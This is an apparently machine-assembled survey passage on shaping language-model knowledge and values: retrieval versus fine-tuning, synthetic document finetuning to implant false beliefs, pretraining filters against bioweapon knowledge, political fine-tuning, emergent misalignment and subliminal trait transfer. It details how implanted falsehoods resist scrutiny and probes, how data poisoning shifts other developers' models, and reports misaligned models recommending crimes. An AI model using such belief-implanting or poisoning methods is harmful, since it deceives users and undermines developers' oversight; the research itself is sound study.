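*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared a general model with 4 billion parameters and a medically fine-tuned one on the full MedQA test set, with and without passages retrieved from a textbook-style collection. Medical fine-tuning raised scores significantly more than retrieval did, and retrieval didn't significantly help either model.

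*MedMeta* (2026) gives more support to retrieval. It tested models on writing the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. When the models were given source material, neither human experts nor language-model judges found a significant difference between MedGemma and the general Gemma. When the models had to rely on memory, the language-model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher. Medical training had apparently helped MedGemma recall and organise what it knew, but made little difference when the relevant evidence was in the prompt.

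The retrieved text was probably more useful in *MedMeta* than on MedQA. A MedQA question often describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. A search based on the patient's symptoms may return textbook passages about those symptoms that don't help to choose between the options. In *MedMeta*, the sources bear directly on the conclusion that the model has to write. Small models may also be worse at using retrieved passages. These explanations are tentative because no single experiment has yet varied both model size and search quality.

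The exam result may also overstate what the fine-tuned model knew. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) notes that gains from training on questions and answers may partly reflect format or shortcuts. Retrieval gives a model no practice at answering questions, so a multiple-choice test may favour the fine-tuned model even if the model using retrieval has access to the same information.

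*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that if a retrieval system's search returns the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. But a reader can open the passage and find the mistake, whereas a false claim stored in the model's weights comes with no source to check. Correcting a retrieved document is also much easier than retraining a model. Retrieval is therefore safer for facts that change, such as drug recalls or a company's latest earnings, even when a trained model does better on exams.

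Training can also be combined with retrieval. With some examples in its prompt, BloombergGPT could turn an ordinary request into Bloomberg Query Language, which fetches figures from the company's databases. *FinGPT* suggests using this ability for retrieval. The model would then need to remember how to write a query, which changes slowly, but could look up recent share prices.

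## Adding and removing facts with whole documents

Retrieval leaves facts outside the model, where a developer can easily correct them. Some developers instead want a model that treats a claim as its own knowledge, or one that never learned about a subject. Researchers have made progress on adding a claim by generating tens of thousands of documents that assume it is true, and on removing a subject by dropping about one in twelve documents from the pretraining text.

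### A world in which the claim is true

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on many generated documents that all present a chosen claim as true. The claim is often false, because safety researchers want to see how a model behaves when it has wrong information about its situation, such as that nobody is testing it. A false claim is also a harder test of the method than a new one, because it may have to displace something the model learned in pretraining.

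Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.3. One of them was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the claim. The team's claims ranged from invented news to violations of basic physics.
2. Describe a world in which it is true. The description includes background and consequences. For a claim that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, it included an invented discoverer, a brain-scanning study and a hedge fund that had used the discovery to improve its predictions.
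3. Generate documents. A language model proposes types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then proposes specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them. The team generated 40,000 for each claim, averaging about 500 tokens, at a cost of roughly $80.
4. Train the model on the documents as plain text, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

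Each generated document also starts with a short tag, which the team leaves out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to produce it. The model can then learn the claim while associating its recitation with the tag, which users never type. Without the tag and the web pages, the models often brought up the claim where it didn't belong. One claim was that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had excellent trial results, and a model trained on it mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy.

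### How deep the belief goes

A model that repeats a claim may have learned only to repeat it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure "belief depth", or how closely an implanted claim behaves like the model's ordinary knowledge. They test whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether the claim resembles a true statement inside the network (internal representation).

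They compared synthetic documents with two cheaper methods. One was a system prompt, for which Claude wrote 20 versions and the team kept the most convincing. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes the weights directly. Like Kaplan and colleagues' account of interference, it treats part of the network as a table that links a vector for a subject, k, to a vector for what the model associates with it. It looks for a change Δ to a weight matrix W that satisfies

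$$(W + \Delta)\,k = v_{\text{new}}, \qquad \Delta K_0 = 0$$

Here v_new represents the new answer, such as 450°F. K₀ holds vectors collected from Wikipedia text, so the second condition keeps the edit from disturbing unrelated knowledge.

For the cake claim, the direct question asked what temperature to use. To test generality, the team asked for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The last request doesn't mention baking temperature, but temperature affects how long an oven lasts, so a model that has learned the claim should account for it in the estimate. As a challenge, the team told Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to think critically and look for contradictions with its other knowledge. Its answer acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still gave 450°F as the correct temperature.

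Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on generality except with the most absurd claims, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. To test the claim about Fibonacci trading, for example, the team asked each model to estimate the annual tuition revenue from graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The model trained on documents estimated $66 million and attributed the growth of such programmes partly to the invented research. The prompted model also cited the research but estimated $23 million. The edited model estimated about $23 million too, but didn't mention the research. One answer from each model can't show that the claim caused the higher estimate, but the answers do show that the first two models used the claim in their reasoning.

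Prompting did much worse on robustness. In one test, the team told each model that its developers had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They then asked about a 2022 Kansas vote on removing abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters rejected the amendment, but the implanted claim was that it had passed 52% to 48%. The prompted and edited models answered correctly, while the model trained on documents said the amendment had passed.

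In another test, a second language model argued against the claim over four turns, saying that such a narrow win couldn't have changed the law so quickly. The trained model called the situation complicated and praised the second model's analysis, but it kept explaining how the amendment had passed, using details from the invented world such as high rural turnout. The prompted model eventually called its own story "problematic".

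To examine internal representations, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a vector h from inside the network and estimates the probability that the statement the model has just processed is true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The team fitted w and b on 200 statements that put things such as companies and plants in the right or wrong category, then applied the probe to the implanted claims. For most claims, it classified the false version as true and the real fact as false. It did the same for claims supplied in a prompt, which hadn't held up in argument, so the test isn't very demanding.

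In a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model. They trained new probes to tell false statements from true ones, including the implanted ones, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all five about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five false accounts of earlier events. Detecting a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be responding to a quirk of the generated documents, which used words of surprise far more often than web pages do.

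### Claims the model resists

The method was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the error when the team showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was false. The team also gave models true and false descriptions of the world together and asked which was more likely. On the most absurd claims, neither prompting nor synthetic documents did well.

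A developer can partly predict which false claims they will succeed in adding to a model. The team had the original model choose between the true and the false answer and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. On most tests, that probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in success between claims.

The success with recent events is less impressive than it sounds because the original model already found many of the false versions plausible. The real events were often surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version was that they hadn't happened. The team's scores also exclude answers that the judge, another language model, labeled ambiguous, so they don't show how often a model gave a vague reply.

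Arguments did little to weaken the model's belief in plausible false claims that had been implanted, but that belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. Similarly, the original model often accepted a false account when a search returned one. Implanted claims may therefore be about as hard to dislodge as the model's other knowledge. A developer who wants an implanted claim to survive in a chatbot with web search would have to control what the search returns.

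A model may answer direct questions about the claim correctly but still ignore the claim in a task where it matters. Some researchers therefore leave out the tag and the web pages when they want a model to act on the claim, although this makes the model more likely to mention the claim at the wrong time. Training a finished chatbot on plain documents can also weaken its chat behaviour, so that it adds unrelated text after an answer. The generated documents need checking too, because a language model writing thousands of them tends to reuse the same names and phrases.

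### Claims supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed between two markers in its system prompt. They assembled about 10,000 false claims in 31 fields and generated documents for each claim. During training, they put a claim between the markers, followed by a document written as if the claim were true, and computed the loss only on the document.

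They then tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on claims it hadn't seen in training. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the claim and didn't mention the prompt as its source, since a model that writes "the provided facts state" is following an instruction. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. After training on documents about 100 claims, it did so 65% of the time, and each tenfold increase in claims added about 10 percentage points, reaching 86% at 10,000 claims.

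Variety across claims mattered more than the number of documents about each. In a separate experiment with 40 claims, increasing the number of documents per claim from one to 100 raised the rate from 21% to 28% in one set of results, and 500 documents raised it only to 32%. However, the test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets.

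One of the claims was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether a model used this claim by asking it for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital and an estimate of the capital's height above sea level. They challenged the model by pointing out that the Canadian government names Ottawa as the capital and asking how it reconciled the two claims. Across the claims, the new model did nearly as well as one trained with ordinary synthetic document finetuning on estimates and on questions about consequences, except for events after its training data ended. It was weaker on practical tasks, where it often cited the prompt, and when a user told it twice that it was wrong.

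Sutradhar and Roger then added a reward signal that penalised any mention of the prompt as a source. With this reward, the model did as well on some tests as one trained with ordinary synthetic document finetuning. They acknowledge, however, that the reward may only have trained the model not to reveal where the claim came from. They also used a method that translates the network's internal state into the words that state makes more likely, and looked for words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words came up often when the original model processed a false claim, but hardly at all in the model trained on documents, even before they added the reward. This makes it less likely that the model was only giving answers that fit the claim while still representing it as false.

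Their method also did less damage to the model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones. They asked models whether things were real or fictional, including famous fictions such as Hogwarts and newly made-up ones such as the "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about a single false claim lost much of this ability, while the model trained on many claims kept most of it. General exam scores didn't reveal the damage, much as medical exams didn't reveal false claims about drugs.

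### Filtering biology out of pretraining

Removing knowledge from a finished model is difficult because most methods only hide it, much as Perplexity's training only hid R1's refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead kept the unwanted text out of pretraining. They wanted to publish models that couldn't help with biological weapons, even after someone downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them.

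They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. A program then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter version removed everything it flagged, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged midtraining documents and removed about half of them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

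The team used a crude filter because they would rather lose useful text than miss dangerous text. It could remove a harmless article that contained the word "pathogen" and one other listed term.

To find out what the models no longer knew, the team used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. The questions have four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the options from the model and scored each possible answer a, with n tokens, separately:

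$$\mathrm{PPL}(a \mid q) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})\Big)$$

The answer with the lowest value is the most predictable one for the model after question q. Dividing by n keeps long answers from scoring worse just because they have more tokens. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

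The team found no noticeable loss in the filtered models' reading comprehension, everyday physical reasoning or performance on exam subjects outside biology. The filter had removed a large amount of text, but other documents replaced it, so the models trained on the same total number of tokens.

The team next tested whether later training could restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, on the documents they had used to design the filter. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also taught the filtered models nothing about the dangerous subjects, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

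This resistance has limits. The attack used less than 0.1% as many tokens as the original training, so a determined attacker could continue for much longer. The filtered models could also use facts supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, so they could still read and reason about biology and lacked only the stored facts.

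Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A model's ability to use supplied facts can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give trusted scientists access to a database of the removed material and withhold it from everyone else.

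### Stronger filters and their costs

Later work has tried to make removal harder to reverse. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Ordinary training changes the weights θ to reduce the loss on the text to keep. Between such steps, they added steps in the opposite direction for the unwanted text:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{keep}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L_{\text{unwanted}}(\theta)$$

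The second step, suppression, makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. When 1-billion-parameter models were fine-tuned on PubMed articles, they needed more than 20 times as many tokens after suppression as after filtering alone to predict new articles as well as an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on enough text can therefore undo filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were supposed to keep, although this trade-off was more favourable in larger models.

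Developers may want to reverse a filter themselves. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says they could do this fairly efficiently without retraining from scratch, while it would still be expensive for an outsider. It also concedes that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, because what matters is how the finished system behaves with users. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping such knowledge and training the model to reveal it only after a special marker, which the developer's software can add but users can't. This keeps the model more useful, but the knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who gets around the marker can reach it.

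The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. This is probably partly because a field has its own vocabulary, so a program can find most of the relevant text, while people can describe or display a behaviour such as deception in almost any words. The report also lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as obstacles. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experiments on pretraining data give slow feedback, since a developer has to train a model before finding out what the filter did.

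Removal can also be a side effect of filtering for quality. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on textbook-like text, some synthetic and some selected from the web. The models did well on reasoning for their size but were weak at recalling facts. This loss was partly deliberate. When Microsoft released Phi-3 in 2024, it explained that it had removed information such as the result of a football match on a particular day, which might be useful to a large model, to leave a small one more capacity for reasoning. Small models store fewer facts anyway, so the Phi models don't show how much of the weakness came from the choice of text. But textbooks explain principles and leave out most names, dates and results, and a model can't recall facts that its training text didn't contain.

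The same techniques can be used for censorship. *Position* (2026) warns that filtering can suppress chosen information, and that anyone who manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. The spread of Chinese state media through web text is evidence that this second danger is realistic.

### What ordinary fine-tuning lacks

Slocum and colleagues varied their documents to find out why the method worked. The first requirement was volume. Models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By comparison, the whole LIMA dataset, which covered hundreds of subjects, had 750,000 tokens. Repeating a smaller collection worked about as well as generating more documents for plausible claims, but not for absurd ones. For example, one absurd claim was that most code reviewers skip any code below a comment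 reading "ignore below". With the same amount of training, belief in it fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000.

To test the effect of variety, the team kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts had produced them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Greater variety made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on the tests of consequences and estimates. A developer who asked only direct questions would therefore conclude that paraphrases were enough, and would end up with a model that could state the claim but seldom used it. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that training on reworded and shuffled biographies worked better than training on a single version, though they tested only recall of the facts themselves.

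Consistency also mattered. When the team revised a set of poor documents, making them agree with the description and state the claim more clearly helped most. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Even a warning at the top of every document that its contents were false weakened belief only in the absurd claims. Only one instruction prevented belief altogether. Before training conversations, the team told the model to pretend that the claim was true, and then removed this instruction for the test. The researchers suspect that the model learned the claim as part of a role rather than as something to assert in its normal answers.

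O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they tried to add false knowledge. They had Claude insert either subtle or drastic errors into the dangerous biology documents, then mixed the results into midtraining. The false documents gave no clear benefit beyond filtering, and fine-tuning on them often improved the filtered models' scores on the real questions. The team suspects that text resembling biology helped the models guess answers from superficial cues. They also think the method failed because Claude had altered each document separately. Although there were many documents, their errors didn't form a single coherent account for the model to learn, and Slocum and colleagues had found such consistency very important.

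An ordinary fine-tuning dataset rarely meets these conditions. Synthetic documents reverse the balance in the counting argument because every document repeats the same claim while the format and tone vary. The method is practical for a single claim, which takes 20 million tokens, but 10,000 claims would need 200 billion tokens, which is no longer a small addition to a finished model's training.

Fine-tuning cannot reproduce the effect of filtered pretraining, however much text it uses, because it starts from weights that already contain the knowledge. Removing knowledge this way requires control of pretraining, and few organisations can afford to pretrain at full scale.

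Both kinds of success concern facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated claims. They say they didn't test larger systems of connected beliefs, or beliefs about what is right.

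## Small datasets that change a model's values

Researchers have also tried to change models' values, mostly political ones, and some have changed them by accident. A few thousand examples can be enough, but the model often learns different values from the ones the examples were written to teach.

### RightWingGPT

In early 2023 David Rozado, an academic in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and its answers scored as left-leaning on 14 of them. To show how cheaply a developer could reverse this, he fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to give right-leaning answers and named it RightWingGPT. The computation cost $300, according to the Manhattan Institute (2023), the think tank that published his findings. The views he wanted the model to favour included support for the traditional family and low taxes, and opposition to drug legalisation (Marginal Revolution, *RightWingGPT*,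 2023).

Rozado started with 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political tests and 489 longer answers to other political prompts, according to his description quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*. Automatic rewording increased the total to roughly 5,000 examples, the figure given in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems*. A right-leaning score on those tests would mainly show that the model had learned the answers, because about two fifths of the original examples were answers to test questions.

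Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and much more text. He trained a new RightWingGPT on 6.8 million tokens from conservative magazines, books by writers such as Thomas Sowell, and right-leaning answers generated by GPT-3.5. He trained LeftWingGPT on 7.6 million tokens of left-leaning equivalents, and a third model, DepolarizingGPT, on material meant to combine the two outlooks.

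One of Rozado's tests, the Political Compass, scores economic views from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and social views from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). The 24 ordinary chatbots he tested averaged −3.7 on economic views and −4.2 on social views. On this test and three others he charts, RightWingGPT shifted to right-leaning scores, LeftWingGPT shifted left, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the centre. Seven further tests gave similar results.

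The two models' scores moved in opposite directions, which matters because fine-tuning can shift political scores even when the text isn't political. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) describes fine-tuning several models on eight datasets and reports no significant difference between the effects of political and non-political datasets. A before-and-after comparison of RightWingGPT alone would therefore be weak evidence that the politics of its training text changed its scores. But RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT started from the same model and trained on similar amounts of text, so the difference between them must come largely from the text's politics.

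RightWingGPT also required only a modest amount of text. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens to implant a single false claim, nearly three times as many as it took to change RightWingGPT's answers across a range of political subjects. However, a political quiz is a much easier test than the tests of belief depth that Slocum and colleagues used.

### Partisan news and Reddit posts

Rozado's datasets included direct answers to political questions, whereas Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used only ordinary documents in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They first removed text that a classifier flagged as potentially hateful. To score RoBERTa on the Political Compass, they had it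 fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree".

The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on, but most shifts were small. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. On average, Reddit text changed its social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the model towards the extremes.

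Feng and colleagues then trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each version. Some of the scores, out of 100, were:

| Partisan text | Hate speech against Black people | Hate speech against white people | Hate speech against men | All misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 88.6 |
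| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.5 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 |

The versions trained on left-leaning text were slightly better at detecting hate speech against Black people and other minorities. Those trained on right-leaning text tended to do better when the targets were white people or men, though the right-leaning Reddit version was the worst of the four on men. When detecting misinformation, the versions trained on left-leaning text were stricter about right-leaning media, and vice versa.

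The differences are mostly a point or two, but they persisted after each version had trained on tens of thousands of the same labelled examples. They also come from practical judgements, which makes them better evidence about values than a quiz score. But some of them may reflect knowledge rather than values, since a model that has read many right-leaning posts may be more familiar with the insults that people on the right complain about.

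A newer experiment is relevant to Elon Musk's plan to rewrite Grok's training text. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, then having it debate users with assigned political profiles. The original model and the Wikipedia version were relatively more likely to adopt the positions of left-wing users, while the Grokipedia version was relatively more receptive to right-wing users, especially radical ones. The two trained versions differed only in their training text, so text written by Grok can evidently change another model's political behaviour.

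### What political tests measure

Most of this evidence depends on political tests, whose scores can change a lot with the wording of the question. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave the Political Compass's 62 propositions to chat models with ten slightly different introductions. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That move is larger than the distance the test's makers put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. The social shift was larger than the average change that Feng and colleagues produced in RoBERTa by training it on partisan Reddit posts or news. Röttger and colleagues report that Feng's team tested six paraphrases of its prompt and six of the propositions, and that the scores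 were least stable for GPT-2, one of the two models the team had trained on partisan text.

The Political Compass Test has no neutral option. When Röttger and colleagues didn't instruct the models to choose, three of the four GPT versions never gave a valid answer, usually saying that an AI has no opinions. Researchers therefore tend to add an instruction that forces a choice. In one such instruction, Röttger and colleagues told the model that if it didn't choose, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die.

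The team also asked two models to express a clear opinion in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5's majority view reversed between multiple choice and free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model's reversed on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. This suggests that the multiple-choice scores partly measured a tendency to pick "agree" rather than political values.

Rozado disputes the comparison with a spinning arrow. He gave each model every test ten times, with randomly chosen text around the questions, and the scores typically varied by only about 8%. He concedes that forced choices are artificial, but in a later report he found the same leftward lean using methods based on free text. One method compared the models' language with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress.

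The two positions are compatible. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Compass under all ten wordings, even though many individual answers changed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and found that most leaned left and libertarian on average, though phrasing, language and answer format strongly influenced the results. *MillStone* (2025) cites a study in which larger models gave consistent value judgements across paraphrases and languages, sometimes more consistent than people's. A test averaged over many wordings can therefore show which way a model leans, but a single score is weak evidence. Scores near the centre are especially ambiguous because random answers also produce them.

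To find out whether a politically fine-tuned model has learned more than a set of answers, researchers have to test it on subjects that its training data doesn't cover. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) report in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* that a small number of ideological examples changed a model's views, and that the change spread to unrelated topics.

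### Insecure code

This kind of spread can be much more dangerous when the training examples are harmful. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests paired with answers containing security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives examples such as praising dictators and recommending crimes.

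Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues judged 20% of the answers to eight selected questions to be misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how widespread the effect was.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear in models trained on either of two control datasets. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, such as a course on computer security. The answers in the educational dataset contained the same flaws as those in the original dataset, so learning to write insecure code wasn't enough to cause the change. The change depended on what the request implied about the person supplying the code.

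The effect also occurs outside programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct ones didn't. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors, which are harder to notice when reading through training data, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

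### The inferred speaker

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which kind of speaker the model imitates. Pretraining text is written by careful experts, con artists and many other kinds of people, and the model learns to imitate all of them. An answer that secretly sabotages someone's program is more typical of a malicious speaker than of a helpful one, so training on such answers may make the malicious speaker's other habits more likely.

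We can describe an idealised version of this with Bayes' rule. After training examples x₁ to xₙ, the odds that the speaker is malicious are

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)}{P(\text{helpful}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{malicious})}{P(x_i\mid \text{helpful})}$$

Suppose the odds that the speaker is malicious start at one in a million, and a malicious speaker is twice as likely as a helpful one to give each insecure answer. After 20 examples, the odds are about even. If the user has asked for insecure code for a course, a helpful speaker is just as likely to supply it, so each likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This matches the result of the control experiment. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow the formula closely. If it did, 6,000 examples would make nearly every answer malicious.

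Wang and colleagues looked for such speakers inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into a large number of features, each with its own direction. They found the features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested each one by adding its direction d to the internal state h:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive α strengthens the feature, and a negative one weakens it. The most influential feature was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features were associated with sarcasm.

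Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training with a reward signal. A reasoning model they rewarded for incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A reward carries far less information than an example answer, which they think suggests that the model already had a representation of such a character and training only had to activate it.

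Nadaf tested the rival explanation that changes which help the model with the narrow task also happen to affect its other behaviour. He ran identical answers through a 14-billion-parameter model under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how the model's internal state differed. He then removed those differences throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. About 82% of the difference lay outside the directions associated with style, which suggests that the model represents a reckless speaker separately from a casual or formal one.

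This is decent evidence that the structure existed before fine-tuning, but it comes from one author and one model. Removing the pattern also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the removal may only have blocked learning from the bad data. The most persuasive control in the original experiment, the educational code, also didn't work on this smaller model. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on Betley and colleagues' datasets, the educational code produced at least as many misaligned answers as the ordinary insecure code.

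OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on bad data also weakens some features, and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour. The model may therefore lose part of its assistant character as well as gain a toxic one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal state on a set of questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people and argues for studying how the training data resembles what the base model already represents. This is a fair objection to the language of personas, but it is compatible with the idea that training strengthens patterns learned earlier.

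The form of the text also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. The speaker explanation would explain this difference, because an answer in a conversation is direct evidence of how the assistant behaves, while a document may only describe someone else. The document format might also be one reason Feng and colleagues' partisan documents had such small effects.

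### Traits passed on through numbers

Training data can change a preference that it never mentions. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through unrelated text. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune the student on about 10,000 of the rest. The student is then more likely to choose the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

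This seems to work because the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. A student with the same original weights may reproduce the teacher's number choices by moving towards the internal state that caused them, which also affects its answers about animals.

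Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used a common shortcut called LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, to adjust it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank r limits how complicated the adjustment can be, and α sets its size. The preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both passed more weakly at higher ranks and not at all when the team trained all the weights. The system prompt also affected the results. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether the same limits apply there.

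A student can pick up something other than its teacher's attitude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared students whose teachers loved or hated the colour crimson. Students named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it. But even students whose teachers hated crimson gave it a higher probability than the original model did, and all the students' representations of unrelated images moved towards the colour. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may become more likely to name a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

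The effect shows a limit of filtering, although a favourite colour is a trivial preference and the effect may not survive ordinary training. OpenAI could search its data for "goblin", but a reader who inspected every number in these datasets would find no reference to cats.

### Values that spread beyond the data

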